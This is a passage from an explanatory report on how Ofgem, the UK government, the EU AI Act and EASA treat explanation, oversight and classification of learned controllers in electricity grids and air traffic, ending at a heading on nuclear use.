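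This list does not include explanation, although Ofgem's examples on customer service, forecasting and trading do. Ofgem says its lists are not exhaustive, and the general practice on explainability still applies. But the list's emphasis matches what happened at Google and Yokkaichi, where safeguards and trials played a larger part than reasons for individual actions. In the foreword, Ofgem's interim chief executive links the stronger expectations on explanation mainly to customer service, pricing and automated decisions about people.

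Much of Ofgem's guidance treats AI as one component of a larger system. A company may be unable to determine how reliable that component is, so Ofgem expects the surrounding people and equipment to provide much of the overall reliability. It suggests comparing the AI system's behaviour with that of a conventional system or a digital twin, which is a simulation that runs alongside the real equipment. Either comparison could trigger an alarm if the controller's behaviour started to change, even if nobody knew how the controller works.

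Ofgem also recommends human oversight, among other safeguards, but warns that people may trust AI too much as well as too little. It mentions the loss of skills as a possible unintended consequence. Both problems limit what oversight can achieve, because an operator who has stopped practising, or who approves every proposal, prevents few errors despite being formally in the loop.

### When a company may use a black box

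Ofgem uses the term "black box" for a system whose users cannot understand and quantify how it generates its output. It lists five kinds of information that may make such a system more transparent. Methods described earlier could supply most of them for a learned grid controller:

| Information Ofgem lists | What a company could provide |
|---|---|
| Model type, logic and decision rules | The form of the policy, or the decision tree if the tree itself is the controller |
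| Training and validation | The simulator, its known gaps and the test results |
| Data and inputs used in training | The range of demand, weather and outages the policy met |
| Factors that most influenced an output | Shapley values, with the weaknesses described earlier |
| Decisions in different scenarios | The policy's actions when engineers change the state of the grid |

Engineers could prepare the information in the first three rows once, before installation, and it would help them decide whether to accept the controller. The information in the last two rows can also concern single decisions. Ofgem does not list the objective separately, although it may be the most revealing item for RL. A planner who saw that the reward omitted N-1 security, as it did in Jendrian and colleagues' study, would know what to check before reading any other explanation.

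Ofgem says that organisations can adopt opaque technology successfully if they deal with the additional uncertainty. They should test the system, use control measures and, where necessary, check its output against reliable data or expert knowledge. They should also consider whether the output comes with a proportionate level of explanation. They then have to decide whether they can tolerate the risk from the remaining uncertainty.

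Ofgem warns that when a black box malfunctions, the result may look the same as normal operation unless someone verifies it separately. Conversely, a sound series of 15 substation changes may look like a malfunction to an operator who has never seen such a series. Both mistakes are hard to avoid by looking at the action alone, so simulating its consequences would be more useful than a general instruction to stay alert.

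This approach is weak because the company judges its own risk. A blackout would harm many people who cannot assess the decision, and a company may underestimate a danger it has never experienced. But Yu's findings suggest that companies are often too cautious, since they carry the risks of a new system while others share in the benefits. Without an agreed way to measure the remaining risk, an outsider has trouble telling whether a company is reckless or just less timid than others.

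### The legal force of the guidance

Ofgem calls its guidance good practice. It is not a licence condition, so a company does not break the rules just by failing to provide the explanations the guidance describes. Legislation, licences and industry codes take precedence if they conflict with the guidance. In the EU, the AI Act makes some duties of this kind binding.

The guidance still matters because companies remain bound by their existing obligations when they use AI. If a learned controller causes a company to breach its licence, the company is still responsible, and Ofgem can impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of its turnover. A convincing explanation of the controller's recommendation would not be a defence, but good records might help the company show how the breach occurred.

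Competition law creates a more direct need for explanation. Ofgem says it is vital that companies can explain how they have reduced the risk of a system that uses AI harming competition, and that they should keep an audit trail of their checks. In grid management, AI may also influence whose electricity a company buys. Ofgem says companies have a duty to be transparent about these choices, so they need to be able to explain how AI influenced them, to a degree that reflects the risk.

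The explanation here is for a generator or battery owner who lost business, or for an authority investigating a complaint. They do not need it within minutes, but it must withstand scrutiny, including from a competitor's lawyer, so an explanation that satisfied a control-room operator might not be enough.

The guidance's appendix on explainability also focuses on the people affected by AI. Ofgem distinguishes transparency, which means responsibly disclosing how an organisation uses AI, from explainability, which includes communicating outcomes and processes in a form that suits the audience. Explanations should enable those affected to understand an output and, where necessary, challenge it. Companies do not necessarily have to publish proprietary code or data, but suppliers should help their customers explain the system's output and give them access to information about how it can fail.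 This partly addresses POST's concern about outsourcing.

### Laboratories, a sandbox and assurance

A company with a novel or high-impact use of AI can discuss it with Ofgem in an AI Reg Lab. Ofgem piloted the labs in February 2025 and has held them every four months since October 2025, publishing high-level findings afterwards. According to the Association of Meter Operators' *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, the July 2026 findings are a reminder that responsible use requires clear accountability, effective governance and attention to outcomes for consumers. The association also reports that Ofgem will use the lessons in future regulation and guidance.

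Ofgem has also proposed a technical sandbox, a controlled environment where companies could test AI systems under regulatory oversight before using them live. It consulted on a 12-month pilot and scheduled a decision for June 2026. The sandbox's value for testing a learned controller would depend on how closely it resembled the real grid, and Grid2Op does not resemble the real grid closely enough.

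A common test environment could still improve on current practice, where developers choose their own scenarios and report their own scores. If the regulator or an independent body chose some scenarios and kept them secret until the test, developers could not tune an agent to them. Ofgem's published description does not specify who would choose the scenarios or whether any would be kept secret.

Ofgem's work on assurance may be the most relevant to learned controllers. Ofgem planned a call for input for summer 2026, and its *Approach to AI assurance in the energy sector* asks for comments on a proposal to introduce good practice guidance. The proposal addresses the uncertainty that Yu found among companies. Guidance on assurance could define what evidence justifies a given level of autonomy, which the current guidance leaves to each organisation. Ofgem is also reviewing frameworks from other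 fields, including the British nuclear regulator's principles for AI.

### AI in Britain's electricity control room

The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, is working on AI for its control room in a programme called Project Volta, which includes the Grand Optimiser. According to Xinhua's *Britain looks to AI to advance clean energy transition* (2026), the Grand Optimiser is meant to improve how NESO directs power stations and batteries, using several digital models that work together over different timescales. NESO expects it could simplify work in the control room and reduce costs. Xinhua does not describe the Grand Optimiser as RL.

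NESO needs automation to handle the growing number of instructions it issues to balance the system. The UK government reports that this number rose tenfold between December 2023 and June 2025, to more than 200,000, but does not state the period this total covers. If it is one month, NESO issues between four and five instructions a minute, and no operator could read a separate explanation for each.

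Decisions are also harder to explain when they involve models that work on different timescales. Suppose a model that plans the day keeps a battery full because it forecasts a shortage in the evening. At three in the afternoon, a second model skips the battery and dispatches a more expensive power station. The second model's calculation shows only that the battery was unavailable, not that the morning's forecast was the reason. To answer a complaint from the battery's owner, NESO would have to trace the decision through both models.

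British grid operation has already benefited from AI forecasting, a less ambitious use of AI than control. Xinhua reports that the start-up Open Climate Fix halved NESO's solar forecasting errors by combining weather forecasts, satellite images and live readings, saving £30 million a year in reserve costs. Forecasts are easier for operators to accept than control actions because operators can compare them with what happened every day and still decide how to respond.

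### Operating the grid by risk instead of fixed rules

The government commissioned a full review from Yu in December 2025. The terms of reference, in the UK government's *Review of AI deployment in the electricity networks* (2025), already mention the prospect of autonomous grids. The government published the finished review, Yu's *AI deployment in electricity networks*, on 8 September 2026. It makes recommendations in four areas: a move to risk-based operation and planning with the help of AI, benefits for consumers from flexible electricity use, clear governance as autonomy increases, and faster deployment of proven tools.

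According to Xinhua, Yu recommends that continuous assessments of the likelihood and impact of disruptions guide grid operation by 2035 and planning by 2036. This could cost less than preparing for fixed worst cases while keeping the system at least as reliable. A national centre would help test AI tools and introduce them across the network.

Risk-based operation would change what an operator has to justify. Under the N-1 rule, operators must prepare for the loss of a line however unlikely it is. In an invented example, a line has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in the next hour. Its failure would overload another line and cause £5 million of damage, and preventing the overload costs £20,000. The expected damage is 0.0001 × £5 million = £500, so an operator following a purely risk-based approach would leave the grid as it is. If a storm raises the chance of failure to 1 in 100, the expected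 damage rises to £50,000 and prevention becomes worthwhile.

The operator's decision now depends on an estimated probability. If the line fails, the operator can no longer defend the decision by pointing to a rule and has to show that the estimate was reasonable. The most useful explanation would state the estimate, the evidence for it and how much it would have to change to reverse the decision. Here the decision reverses at a probability of £20,000 / £5 million, or 1 in 250.

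RL would fit this way of operating better than it fits N-1, because an RL controller weighs good and bad outcomes by how often they occur in training. But this only works if the simulator produces rare failures about as often as they occur in reality, or if engineers correct for the difference. A controller that was not trained on the storm could act as if the 1 in 10,000 figure always applied.

In the interim plan, Yu suggests creating the "world's most experienced control room operator" by training AI on records of real grid operation and on simulations that include extreme events such as the Iberian blackout. This would give a controller experience no person could have, though it would help most in emergencies that resemble past ones.

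### Handing over responsibility in stages

Yu uses "autonomy" to mean that certain grid functions run automatically within defined parameters and safety frameworks. This is closed-loop control with limits, as at Yokkaichi, and the grid still involves people. Yu warns in the interim plan that autonomy without suitable safety and assurance frameworks creates new risks, and that progress in one area depends on progress in others. For example, decentralised control can perform poorly without enough information about the state of the network.

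In its vision paper, published on the same day as the review, the government explores a future in which the energy system largely runs itself. AI agents representing power stations, batteries and consumers would coordinate continuously, while people set goals and limits. The government presents this as a scenario for testing current arrangements, not as a prediction or recommendation.

In the scenario, a control-room operator is formally responsible for the network's security but cannot meaningfully examine the decisions of a system that processes thousands of variables a second. More explanations would hardly help, because the operator could read only a few of them. The government suggests that attention would have to move from who made a decision to how people set up the system that made it. A global explanation of what the system may do would then matter, as would ways to observe, audit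 and reverse its actions.

The government raises the possibility of managing the transition through staged deployment, shadow operation and a gradual transfer of responsibility. In shadow operation, a controller runs on live data and engineers record its proposals, but nobody carries them out. Engineers can then compare the proposals with what operators did, at no risk to the grid.

Shadow operation can test an RL controller's individual proposals but not whole plans like the one in the TenneT example. If a plan takes three steps and operators do not carry out the first, the controller's next proposal responds to a grid that its own plan would not have produced. Engineers would still have to simulate the complete plan and later try it under supervision.

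The government also wants credible ways to fall back to less autonomous operation. It recognises that people may lose the expertise to challenge decisions or step in, even while they remain formally accountable.

The vision paper asks for evidence on how to "stage autonomy safely", with responses due by 6 November 2026. The government plans to respond to Yu's review in Britain's first AI for Clean Energy Strategy, which was expected before the end of 2026 according to Yu's interim plan. The strategy is to set out next steps on specific reforms, such as changes to funding, legislation or regulation.

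## What the EU AI Act requires of controllers in critical infrastructure

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will make some duties to explain legally binding, whereas Ofgem's guidance is only good practice. These duties apply mainly to AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. A learned controller's classification depends on its purpose, what could happen if it failed, and which company uses it.

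Suppose a European transmission company trains an RL controller to relieve congestion. Every five minutes, the controller reads the flows on all lines, then switches bus couplers or changes the output of power stations to keep every line within its thermal limit. An operator watches but does not have to approve each action. The grid's automatic protection still disconnects any line that stays overloaded too long.

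### When a controller counts as a safety component

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates or because its use is listed in Annex III. Point 2 of Annex III covers AI systems intended as safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. It does not list railways, air traffic or chemical plants.

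The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission would apply the list. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) sums up the draft's approach to infrastructure as three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

1. It is intended for use as a safety component.
2. It serves the management and operation of one of the listed sectors.
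3. The company that uses it is a "critical entity", which means that a member state has identified it as such under the EU's directive on the resilience of critical entities.

The congestion controller clearly meets the second condition. The third depends on whether the member state has given the company the required status, and the same controller would fall outside the high-risk class at a company without it. A company does not have to reveal its status to a supplier, since it can demand compliance in the contract.

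The first condition is the difficult one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gives a new definition of "safety component". A component can now qualify in either of two ways:

- **By purpose:** The provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to people's health and safety or to property.
- **By consequence:** Its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of persons or property.

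*High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, points out that the second test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

For critical infrastructure, however, the Commission's draft accepts only systems that perform one of six safety functions: detecting dangerous situations, detecting the need for maintenance, preventing harm, limiting harm, mitigating its consequences, or supervising another safety system. The system must also directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. This leaves little room for the test by consequence. If the draft and the regulation conflict, the regulation prevails. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

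The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, two months before the new definition became law. The Florence School of Regulation, a research centre in Italy, expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026 (*The AI Act in the electricity sector*). They do not appear to have come out by early December.

### Four versions of the congestion controller

Small changes to the controller can change its classification. No official example describes a controller that relieves congestion, so the answers below are estimates based on the law and the draft.

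| Version | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Relieves overloads and acts by itself | Probably | It directly protects the lines |
| Relieves overloads by advising an operator | Unclear | Same purpose, but the draft exempts many tools that only inform operators |
| Minimises cost, choosing only among actions that a separate program has found secure | Probably not | A failure would mainly cost money |
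| Minimises cost and switches the grid without such a check | Probably | A failure could overload lines |

The first version is meant to keep lines from overheating, which can damage equipment and endanger people nearby. The closest official example comes from road traffic. The Commission considers an AI system high-risk if it monitors traffic and adjusts the traffic lights, but not if it analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change.

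Under the draft, it matters whether a backup system could prevent the damage, so the company could argue that the grid's automatic protection would disconnect an overloaded line before anyone came to harm. But disconnecting a line can overload others, so the backup can protect the equipment and still contribute to a blackout. It is uncertain how much a blackout counts, because the draft cites large-scale danger to life and health as one reason for the rules on critical infrastructure, but its tests concentrate on physical damage to the infrastructure itself.

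The second version is harder to classify because the draft is inconsistent about advisory systems. Its general rule is that human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, since only the intended purpose counts. On that basis, moving the controller from closed-loop control to advisory mode should not change its classification. But the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page often depend on whether the system or a person acts. One example is a system that warns the control centre of impending outages so that operators can switch loads. The Commission does not consider it high-risk, partly because it does not act by itself and a false warning does not cause an outage.

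That argument does not fully apply to switching advice. A false warning may cause no harm, but an operator who follows a bad switching recommendation can overload a line. The Commission also does not discuss what happens if operators come to rely on the system's warnings and it then misses an outage.

Two other examples on the page describe almost identical systems, which detect anomalies in data from a working electricity grid and support people's decisions. The one the Commission considers high-risk supports decisions on critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. The other passes anomalies to an operator for checking, and the Commission finds that it has no direct safety function. A company whose tool detects anomalies in grid stability and passes them to an operator could cite either example.

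The water examples make the line between high-risk and exempt systems even harder to draw. A system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water is high-risk, even though it only makes predictions, as the exempt outage-warning system does.

### If the controller only optimises cost

The amended Act does not count a system as a safety component if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, efficiency, automation or similar purposes. This exclusion does not apply if the system's failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

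The third and fourth versions differ for this reason. In the third, a conventional program first simulates every permitted action, including what would happen if further grid elements were lost, and removes the insecure ones. The controller then picks the cheapest of the rest. If the controller fails, the company may pay a power station more than necessary, but the grid stays within its limits. Without the check, a controller designed only to minimise cost could still cause harm if it failed, because it could choose an action that overloads several lines.

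The Act therefore gives companies a sensible reason to put an independent conventional safeguard around a learned controller, as ENEOS Materials did at Yokkaichi. Adding an explanation to the screen would not change the controller's classification.

A controller's reward can show whether it optimises only cost. The reward in Marzari and colleagues' grid tasks also covers grid survival and overloaded lines, so a company could hardly describe such a controller as a pure cost optimiser. Legally, however, the provider determines the intended purpose, and the Act requires the provider to document the system's objective only if the system is high-risk. A misleading description could therefore keep the regulator from seeing the evidence against it.

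It is also unclear how the rules apply to a controller whose failure could destroy an expensive transformer without endangering anyone. The general definition mentions property, but the limit on the exclusion for optimisers mentions only health and safety.

The Commission gives a system that controls fire alarms as its high-risk example for data centres, and it exempts systems that optimise the network or predict its load. A cooling controller like Google's looks closer to the exempt systems if it saves energy within fixed temperature limits and has conventional rules as a backup.

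### The exemption for minor tasks

Even a system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk. The provider must show that the system does at least one of the following:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
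- prepares for an assessment that someone else will make.

This exemption is unlikely to help the congestion controller. McCann FitzGerald points out that a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than the supporting tasks the exemption is meant for. The Commission adds that a provider cannot obtain the exemption simply by requiring a person to take part. The provider also cannot obtain it by splitting one system into modules that look harmless, because the draft treats AI components that jointly serve a high-risk purpose as one system.

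A provider that relies on the exemption must still document its assessment and register the system, and authorities may request the assessment, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the amendments (2026). These duties do not apply to a company that concludes its controller is not a safety component, because Annex III then does not cover the controller. The company may therefore keep no written record of the most disputed decision, which is whether advice on switching has a safety function.

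### The duties that concern explanation

If the congestion controller is high-risk, the Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A grid company that trains a controller for its own control room is both. The July 2026 amendments did not change the articles on logging, information for deployers and human oversight.

The provider's first duty is to write technical documentation that describes the system's general logic, its main design choices and what the system is designed to optimise. For the congestion controller, this means the reward and its weights, which Ofgem's list for black boxes does not mention separately. But the documentation is for authorities, so operators may never see it.

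The system must also record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works. The rule does not require it to record the reasons for its actions. Providers and deployers generally have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a major investigation, since the expert panel on the Iberian blackout needed almost a year, so the company would have to preserve the relevant logs for longer after an incident.

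Article 13 of the Act comes closest to a general requirement for explanation. It requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could create risks. For the congestion controller, they might state the range of demand and weather in the training data and warn that the policy was never trained on two simultaneous line failures. That information addresses doubts about unseen conditions more directly than a list of influential inputs would.

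The instructions must also describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This phrase suggests that a system does not need a separate explanation function if deployers can interpret its output by other means.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The system's design must allow the people who oversee it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

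- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency towards overreliance
- interpret the output correctly, taking account of the available tools
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because an operator can know about it and still approve a bad proposal when busy. The students in the formaldehyde experiment may have relied too much on their assistant without noticing. Training that exposes operators to deliberately bad advice would probably do more than a warning in the manual, but the Act does not specify it.

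Stopping the controller can also leave the grid insecure. If an operator stops it after seven steps of a 15-step switching plan, the grid stays in a temporary arrangement that may not withstand the loss of another line. The company needs a tested way to return to a secure arrangement from every intermediate step, because an operator with only a stop button would have to work one out during an emergency.

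The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This requirement should settle in advance whether operators may stop the controller, whereas operators at Yokkaichi had to ask by phone. The amendments weakened a separate, general duty to ensure that staff understand AI, but Lewis Silkin notes that deployers of high-risk systems must still train overseers.

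Providers of most Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, assess their own compliance. According to the EU's amending regulation, outside assessment bodies are currently involved only with biometric systems among the Annex III areas. Therefore, no independent expert has to check whether operators can interpret the congestion controller's output before it is used.

### What the Act does not require

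None of these duties requires a particular explanation method or a reason for every action. The Act also does not require providers to test whether explanations are faithful, although an explanation that misled operators about the output would do little to help them interpret it correctly.

*AI in Critical Infrastructure* (Wala, 2024) cites other researchers who found that the Act requires comprehensive documentation and effective oversight, but not techniques for explaining AI or models that are transparent by design. Wala still prefers interpretable models because their transparency makes compliance more straightforward. This is a reasonable practical argument, but a decision tree without logs, instructions or a safe way to stop it would not comply. Wala also treats critical infrastructure in general as high-risk, which is broader than the list in Annex III.

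A neural network could probably comply if operators saw the simulated consequences of each proposal, knew the conditions in which the policy was tested and could overrule it. For a switching command, interpreting the output may mean little more than knowing what the command will do to the grid. An authority could instead decide that interpretation requires some explanation of why the policy chose the command. The Commission has announced further guidelines on the duties for high-risk systems, which could settle which reading applies.

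The right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure. The article lets people who are significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk Annex III system ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, but it expressly excludes the critical infrastructure systems in point 2 of that annex. A hospital that lost power after a switching error could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation from the grid company.

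The exclusion is understandable for decisions that affect a whole region, since a blackout could lead to millions of requests. It is less convincing when a controller repeatedly cuts off the same small group of customers, who would have to use other laws or complain to a regulator.

The Act does not determine who pays for damage caused by an AI system. According to the Florence School of Regulation, the EU's rules on defective products now cover software and AI, but national liability law covers other harm, including damage to the grid from a malfunctioning AI system. For operators worried about accountability, the Act therefore contains rules on training and authority, but little about who is to blame when an operator follows bad advice.

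### Air traffic and railways

The Act affects air traffic controllers and railway staff mostly through their sectors' own laws. Annex I divides the EU's product laws into two sections. Systems under Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. For systems under Section B, which includes railway law and parts of aviation law, only a few articles of the Act apply directly. The sector's own rules are supposed to include requirements corresponding to the Act's provisions on matters such as documentation, logging, transparency and oversight.

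For civil aviation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) provide that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components. The Commission must therefore consider the requirements on interpretation and oversight but can adapt them to aviation. An RL tool that advises air traffic controllers would not automatically be subject to the same requirements as the grid controller, even if both had the same design, so the aviation regulator's guidance on explanation is especially important.

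The amendments also moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission's new rules under machinery law must reflect the Act's high-risk requirements by August 2028. Learned controllers in factories may therefore come under the Act's principles, even though Annex III does not list chemical plants or manufacturing.

### The timetable and the missing standards

The amendments postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties would apply to the congestion controller from 2 December 2027.

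A controller already in service by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) It is unclear how the design-change rule applies to RL. Suppose the company installs its controller in November 2027 and retrains it every spring with new data. The network's structure and the reward stay the same, but the policy may behave differently after each round. If retraining does not count as a significant design change, the policy could change many times without coming under the high-risk duties. A change to the reward would be easier to recognise as a significant design change.

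Companies can start gathering evidence before 2027. The amended Act lets providers test Annex III systems in real conditions before putting them into service, either alone or with the company that will use them. Member states must also have at least one regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. A grid company could use either arrangement to run a period of supervised advice like the one at Yokkaichi.

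Technical standards for high-risk systems are late, which matters because a system that conforms to a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still under development.

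A quality management standard can help a company organise its work, but it does not specify how well an operator must be able to interpret a switching proposal. Until there is a standard on transparency or human oversight, each provider has to argue for itself that its system meets the requirements.

### Whether the definition is too narrow

Electricity companies had trouble with the scope of the Act before the latest changes. *How AI Is Shaping EU Electricity Grids* (Curro, Andreadou and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, presents data from European distribution companies on how they were implementing the Act. The Florence School of Regulation cites it on the uncertainty over which electricity-sector systems are high-risk. The report appeared in December 2025, before the draft guidelines and the new definition, so it cannot show whether either has made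 the classification clearer.

According to the Florence School, stakeholders and researchers often criticise the definition of a safety component as too narrow. Their example is demand-side management, which shifts electricity use to different times. A program that optimises electric car charging to use cheap power would add 700 megawatts of demand, as much as a large power station produces, if it started 100,000 7-kilowatt chargers at once. Whether such a program is high-risk may depend on how direct the link between its failure and harm must be. The Commission does not consider a system that forecasts grid imbalances high-risk because it sees no direct link to potential harm, although it accepts that errors could affect grid stability and disrupt supply.

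The EU's legislators had the opposite concern. They argue in the amending regulation that the old definition was unclear and risked classifying more systems as high-risk than their dangers justified. This argument is persuasive for many tools. Electricity demand forecasts, for example, are easy to check against actual demand, and operators already plan for errors. Full documentation and oversight duties could delay such a tool without making the grid much safer.

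The argument is weaker for switching advice, because an operator with little time may have no realistic alternative to the controller's proposal, especially if it is part of a long plan. Air traffic controllers in MUFASA accepted more advice when they were busy, so the formal right to refuse is a poor measure of the system's influence. A better test would be whether the operator can check the proposal independently in the time available. GridOptions would do well on this test because operators see its plans the day before and can examine the N-1 results. An RL agent that proposed 15 substation changes during an emergency would do badly, even if it only gave advice.

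The Commission could include such a test in the final guidelines, with an example of a controller that relieves congestion. It could also recommend that companies record why they consider a switching assistant not to be a safety component. Keeping this record would cost far less than meeting the full high-risk duties, and it would give investigators a starting point if the assistant's advice later contributed to a blackout.

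## What aviation and nuclear safety regulators require

The AI Act leaves most requirements for learned controllers in air traffic to aviation law, and nuclear sites have their own safety regulators. Both industries approve software using methods that long predate machine learning and depend on tracing what a program does back to what its designers intended. Nobody can do this with a large neural network, so regulators have to decide what other evidence they will accept and whether it must include an explanation.

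### Levels of authority in aviation

In the second issue of its machine learning concept paper (March 2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. The operator's need for explanation depends on that level of authority.

| Level | Who decides and acts | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information from the system | Nothing beyond existing rules for displays |
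| 1B | The person, with advice from the system | Enough to use the advice in a decision |
| 2A | The system does some tasks to help the person, who can always override it | What the system has decided and done |
| 2B | Person and system pursue a shared goal and discuss how to reach it | Enough to negotiate with the system |
| 3A | The system, while a person monitors it remotely | Enough to override it when necessary |
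| 3B | The system alone | Nothing, because there is no operator |

Level 1B corresponds to advisory mode, while Levels 2 and 3 include different forms of closed-loop control. A small design choice, such as what happens to unanswered advice, can change a system's level. The MUFASA experiment's setting in which unanswered advice lapsed fits Level 1B, while the setting in which the computer carried out that advice looks more like Level 2.

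Operators need more explanation as the system gains authority, up to the point where it runs without an operator. Engineers, authorities and accident investigators need explanations at every level of authority.

EASA also considers how much harm a failure could cause. Air traffic software has four assurance levels, with level 1 the strictest. For now, EASA accepts supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, only at levels 3 and 4. It accepts unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, only at level 4. These limits exist because engineers do not yet have accepted ways to meet some of the more demanding objectives, so a better on-screen explanation would not remove them.

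### Explanations for engineers and investigators

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, on how a system produces its results. It distinguishes engineers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and investigators, who want detailed insight into the model, from pilots and air traffic controllers, who want information suited to their current task.

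For the first group, EASA sets nine objectives. A company that seeks approval should:

- identify who needs explanations, what expertise they have and what they need to know
- choose and document methods that explain the model as a whole, a single output or both
- give an indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty
- monitor whether the inputs, the outputs and the confidence stay within specified limits
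- record the results of this monitoring, along with the data that safety staff and investigators need.

The explanations should at least clarify how inputs lead to outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that the model has no unintended behaviour. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a neural network for detecting aircraft that misclassified a traffic cone as a helicopter. It had learned from images of the Robinson R66, whose triangular rotor pylon is shaped much like a cone. A test can reveal such a mistake, but engineers need to know its cause to choose the right additional training images.

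Six of the nine objectives deal with confidence, monitoring and recording, and a company could meet them without explaining any decision. These six mainly address doubts about conditions not seen in training. Monitoring has to cover the distribution of the inputs as well as their range, because two measurements can each be normal even if their combination never occurred in training.

The confidence objective is hard to meet with RL. A policy often assigns a probability to each action, but displaying that number would not show operators how likely the action is to be safe. A probability of 95 percent means only that the policy rates the action far above the alternatives, not that the action is safe 95 times out of 100. To measure how often it is safe, engineers would have to compare the policy's choices with their results in many situations.

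Under EASA's objectives, accident records should also let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and identify when cooperation between the person and the system broke down. In addition to a log of the system's decisions, this may require voice recordings or images of what the person did at the workstation. An investigator could check, for example, whether a human controller had time to read an explanation before accepting the advice.

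EASA considers explainability impractical without learning assurance, which is evidence that the training process was sound and that the model works on data it was not trained on. Explanations therefore add to the testing a company has to do rather than replace it.

### Explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers

EASA proposes judging an explanation to a system's user by its understandability, relevance, level of abstraction, timeliness and validity. Suppose a system advises an air traffic controller to turn an aircraft 10 degrees left. The explanation "It will then pass 7 miles behind the other aircraft" is relevant and short enough to use. A ranking of 200 inputs has the wrong level of abstraction, and even a good explanation is useless if it arrives after the last safe moment to turn. If validity means that the explanation matches what drove the advice, it includes faithfulness,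 which Ofgem's guidance leaves out.

Designers have to balance the user's needs against the mental effort of processing an explanation. That balance depends on how they read EASA's definition, which refers to how a system produces its results. The sentence about 7 miles describes a consequence of the advice, so on a strict reading it would not be an explanation. But explanations at Level 1B are meant to help people decide, and describing consequences does that well. TenneT's operators completed their tasks with GridOptions by comparing the consequences of its plans. A rule requiring systems to show how the model reached its advice could fill the screen with information that controllers do not use.

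EASA treats explanation as one of several influences on trust, and notes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust in the system. Other influences include the user's experience with the system, its reliability, and whether its result matches what the user expected. This last influence is similar to strategic conformance, which clearly affected acceptance in MUFASA.

EU certification rules for large aeroplanes already require flight decks that help crews avoid and manage errors. EASA notes that the main regulation on air traffic services has no comparable requirements for equipment design, so there are no existing provisions to which it could add human-factors rules for AI.

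### Reinforcement learning in EASA's guidance and rules

The 2024 concept paper describes RL but leaves guidance on it to a later issue. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue, which adds RL, symbolic AI (systems that reason from explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 systems. Comments were due by 12 August.

The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the opening chapters of the new issue. EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learning system, and aims instead to keep the uncertainty within known bounds. For Level 3, it introduces "delegated oversight", in which an independent system does the monitoring a person would otherwise do. EASA also wants to credit AI systems that make operations safer overall by allowing their required assurance level to fall by one step, though never where a failure could be catastrophic.

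Much of EASA's earlier guidance concerns whether the training data are correct, complete and representative. An RL agent generates its own data by acting in a simulator, so extending the framework to RL means that a company also has to justify the simulator and the reward. An accurate data set of real traffic can still contain no information about the states that an untrained agent reaches while exploring.

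The concept papers are not binding, but EASA is also writing rules and published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal contains detailed specifications on trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the specifications are meant to align with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA added RL to its draft guidance nearly seven months after publishing the proposal.

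*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes EASA's proposal as a set of general standards for systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them. The comment period closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to the comments as of September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to individual parts of aviation. A company that wants approval for an RL assistant in air traffic control therefore has draft guidance to work from, but no finished rule. The current phase of EASA's programme runs until 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

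### Why learned systems are hard to assess for nuclear use

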